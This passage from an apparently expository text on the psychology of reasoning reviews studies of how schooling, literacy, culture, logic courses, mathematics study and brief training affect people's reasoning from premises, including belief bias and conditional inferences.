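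John Gay presented a problem as a folk tale. Two suitors threaten to kill a girl's father unless he accepts one of them. One says the father must take money *and* sickness, and the other says he must take money *or* sickness. Kpelle adults, with and without schooling, gave wrong answers no more often than American college students. The Americans gave more right answers because about a fifth of the Kpelle replies did not choose between the suitors as the story required. Almost all of these replies, including one that it would be better to die than to accept either man, came when both suitors offered something bad.

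Cole and Scribner concluded that there was no evidence for a "primitive" logic. They had found no reasoning that broke the law of contradiction, and the Kpelle made the same kinds of error as Mary Henle's graduate students in New York, disputing premises or adding their own.

### Is it reading or school?

Jeanne Kurvers, a Dutch researcher on adult literacy, gave five simple problems to immigrants in the Netherlands who spoke Berber, Somali or Turkish (*From context to text*, 2017). Literate adults with about four years of primary school based their reasons on the premises 67 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for adults who could not read and 33 per cent for kindergarten children from the same communities. One problem stated that all women in Markey are married and that Fatma is not, and asked whether Fatma lives in Markey. Some of those who could not read said that they knew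 Fatma and she lived here. Another saw that the question could mean two things and asked, "Should I give my opinion, or react on your words?"

People usually learn to read at school, but the Vai of Liberia have their own script, which they learn outside school. In an experiment that Scribner and Cole published in 1981, Vai who could not read gave reasons from the premises 27 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for those who read only the Vai script and 50 per cent for those who had been to school. Schooling therefore seems to matter more than reading, although schooled people still relied on something other than the premises half the time.

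Kurvers found that awareness of language best predicted success on the reasoning problems. For example, she asked whether somebody could write down "a baby is very old", and one adult who could not read said no, because a baby is not old. Scores on such language tasks correlated 0.77 with scores on the reasoning problems, compared with 0.39 for a non-verbal intelligence test. The language tasks and the reasoning problems overlap, since both require people to consider a sentence apart from whether it is true. Osherson and Markman thought children must learn to do this with tautologies.

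G. Haan, a student in Amsterdam, tested the inference without relying on words. Haan showed three red boxes, each with a ping-pong ball inside, to people who could not read, then closed and hid the boxes, brought one back and asked what was in it. They answered correctly 69 per cent of the time. Haan also told people that all three of Haan's brothers lived in Rotterdam and that Jan was one of them, and asked where Jan lived. Only 25 per cent of these answers were correct, though the inference is nearly the same. One man objected that he had heard where the brothers lived but not where Jan lived. However, the box task also removed any need to trust or remember what a stranger said, because people had seen the balls for themselves.

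### A distant planet

If unschooled adults can reason from unfamiliar premises but do not think the question calls for it, a change of setting should be enough to help them. *Reasoning From Unfamiliar Premises* (Dias, Roazzi and Harris, 2005) tested illiterate adults who had never been to school and adults with limited schooling. Every problem had a premise that was either outside their knowledge or contrary to their experience. With minimal prompting, both groups answered from experience, as Luria's villagers had. When explicitly asked to imagine that the premises were about a distant planet, both groups reasoned accurately and justified their answers from the premises. *Logical reasoning and fantasy contexts* (Dias, Roazzi and colleagues, 2005) found that make-believe eliminated the difference between five-year-olds in England and Brazil who went to school and those who did not.

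Nobody can learn logic from one sentence about a planet, so these adults must already have been able to make the inferences. But a remote setting is not enough by itself. In one of Kurvers's problems, all stones on the moon are blue and a man finds a stone there. People who could not read still answered that they had never been to the moon, or that the stone must be brown like the ones outside. Putting a problem inside a story did not help them either, though it seemed to help the children. The explicit request to think of another world probably made the difference, because it removed the question of whether the premises were true.

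Scribner argued that schooled people have learned a way of talking, or "genre", in which one takes the speaker's statements as given and answers from them alone. In school arithmetic, for example, pupils must solve problems about invented people using only what the problem states. Learning this genre explains why a few years of school change so much and why the planet setting worked. It also fits Scribner's finding that most of the unschooled people she tested answered some problems from the premises and others from their own knowledge.

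The results from schooled people support the same conclusion. University students accept affirming the consequent (AC) with abstract material more than half the time, which they would not do if school taught people which arguments are valid. They have learned to stay within the premises, but they still make mistakes about what the premises establish. Unschooled people may lack more than the genre, though. The man who twice lost a premise about the goat had trouble before any question of convention arose, perhaps because people remember a statement poorly when they see no reason to remember it.

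### Seoul and Michigan

People with similar schooling may still differ in how readily they set aside what they know. In 2002 Ara Norenzayan and colleagues gave the belief-bias test to 99 Korean students in Seoul and 87 European American students in Michigan. Unsworth and Medin, in *Cultural Differences in Belief Bias Associated with Deductive Reasoning*, reprint the shares who judged each type of argument valid:

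| | Korean | European American |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 87% | 92% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 63% | 77% |
| Invalid, believable | 18% | 27% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 10% | 16% |

Belief changed acceptance of valid arguments by 24 percentage points for the Koreans and 15 for the Americans. The two groups did equally well on abstract arguments, so Norenzayan and colleagues concluded that Koreans were less inclined to separate an argument's form from its content.

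Unsworth and Medin noticed that the Koreans said "valid" less often for every type of argument. Allowing for this, they found that the two groups told valid from invalid arguments equally well. For unbelievable conclusions *d′* was 1.67 for the Koreans and 1.71 for the Americans, and for believable ones it was 2.08 and 2.02. The groups also differed little in belief bias, which equal accuracy alone would not guarantee. For invalid arguments, belief changed acceptance by 8 points among the Koreans and 11 among the Americans. Averaged over valid and invalid arguments, the effect was 16 points for the Koreans and 13 for the Americans.

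### Logic courses

University logic courses teach validity directly. In 1986 Patricia Cheng, Keith Holyoak, Richard Nisbett and Lindsay Oliver gave students Wason's selection task before and after a one-semester logic course with about 40 hours of teaching. The course made no significant difference. According to a research summary on Grantome, a database of grants, teaching people formal rules did not help even immediately afterwards, but teaching them a pragmatic schema, such as the one for permissions, improved their reasoning both immediately and a week or two later.

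The selection task is a hard test of a logic course, since people who accept modus tollens (MT) when it is shown to them still fail to turn over the 7. So in *Does studying logic improve logical reasoning*, Attridge, Aberdein and Inglis (2016) used a more sophisticated measure of abstract conditional reasoning with students on a formal logic course. Students who had studied some logic before improved significantly, but beginners did not. They concluded that logical thinking can be taught, given enough exposure. Alternatively, students who choose to study more logic may be the ones it suits.

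Stenning (1995), in *Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Graphical and Sentential Logic Teaching*, had already found a more favourable result. He compared a course that used Hyperproof, a program that teaches logic with diagrams, with a traditional course based on rules for manipulating sentences. Logic teaching improved students' performance on a range of verbal reasoning problems outside the course, but which method worked better depended on the student's aptitudes.

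### Mathematics and other subjects

Training in some subjects may improve logical reasoning without teaching logic directly. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett studied graduate students in four fields and found that training in law, medicine and psychology improved reasoning about conditionals, while training in chemistry did not. Lawyers, doctors and psychologists deal with rules that have exceptions and effects that have several possible causes. This may give them practice at thinking of cases where q is true but p is not, which "if p, then q" allows.

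Attridge and Inglis (2013), in *Advanced mathematical study and the development of conditional reasoning skills*, followed students who had gone on to study either mathematics or English literature after it stopped being compulsory. The mathematicians' conditional reasoning changed more, although nobody had taught them the logic of "if". But it moved towards what psychologists call the "defective" conditional, in which "if p then q" has a bearing only when p is true, and not towards the textbook one. The table shows which arguments fit each reading:

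| Reading of "if p then q" | Arguments that a person accepts | Textbook answers out of four |
|---|---|---|
| If and only if | MP, MT, AC, DA | 2 |
| Relevant only when p is true | MP | 3 |
| Textbook | MP, MT | 4 |

A student who moves from the top row to the middle one stops making both common errors but also gives up MT, which is valid. They might still reach MT by supposing p and finding a contradiction, a method mathematicians use constantly. According to a Mathematical Association of America review of a later book by Inglis and Attridge, there is convincing evidence that studying mathematics helps students reject invalid inferences. This held even in studies where mathematics students started out no better at reasoning than others, so it is not just that logical people choose mathematics.

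### Short lessons

Most laboratory training takes less than an hour and often aims mainly to explain the word "necessarily", in case people have misunderstood it. Ghasemi and colleagues summarise three such studies. In 1994 Evans, Newstead, Allen and Pollard found that simply telling people to consider logical necessity did not reduce their errors. A fuller explanation, which stressed that a conclusion must follow and not merely be possible, reduced belief bias but did not eliminate it. Misunderstanding the question therefore explains some of the bias, but people still rely on their beliefs after a careful explanation.

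Jamie Prowse Turner and Valerie Thompson taught people about logical necessity with explanations and Venn diagrams, which represent categories as overlapping circles. Participants became more accurate on syllogisms with necessary conclusions and on those with conclusions that were only possible. A diagram may help because it shows a possibility that people forget. If some cyclists are vegetarians and all surgeons are cyclists, the drawing has room for the vegetarian cyclists outside the surgeons' circle.

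In 2020 Rachel Stephens and colleagues gave people instruction and practice on conditional arguments, with immediate feedback on each one. Afterwards people accepted more valid arguments and fewer invalid ones, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just stricter. Their judgements of inductive strength also moved closer to logical validity. This has a drawback, because an invalid conclusion may be very likely, and someone who has learned to reject affirming the consequent (AC) as proof should still treat it as evidence. The students trained by Ghasemi and colleagues did keep validity and believability separate.

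Evidence that such gains last comes mostly from other kinds of problem. Ghasemi and colleagues cite studies in which short training against common biases still helped several months later, and one in which it improved decisions outside the laboratory. In other experiments, a brief explanation of puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem helped people give more correct answers, even in their first, hurried response. Training in deduction has been less successful when people care about the conclusion. A short lesson did not remove the political bias that Gampa and colleagues found.
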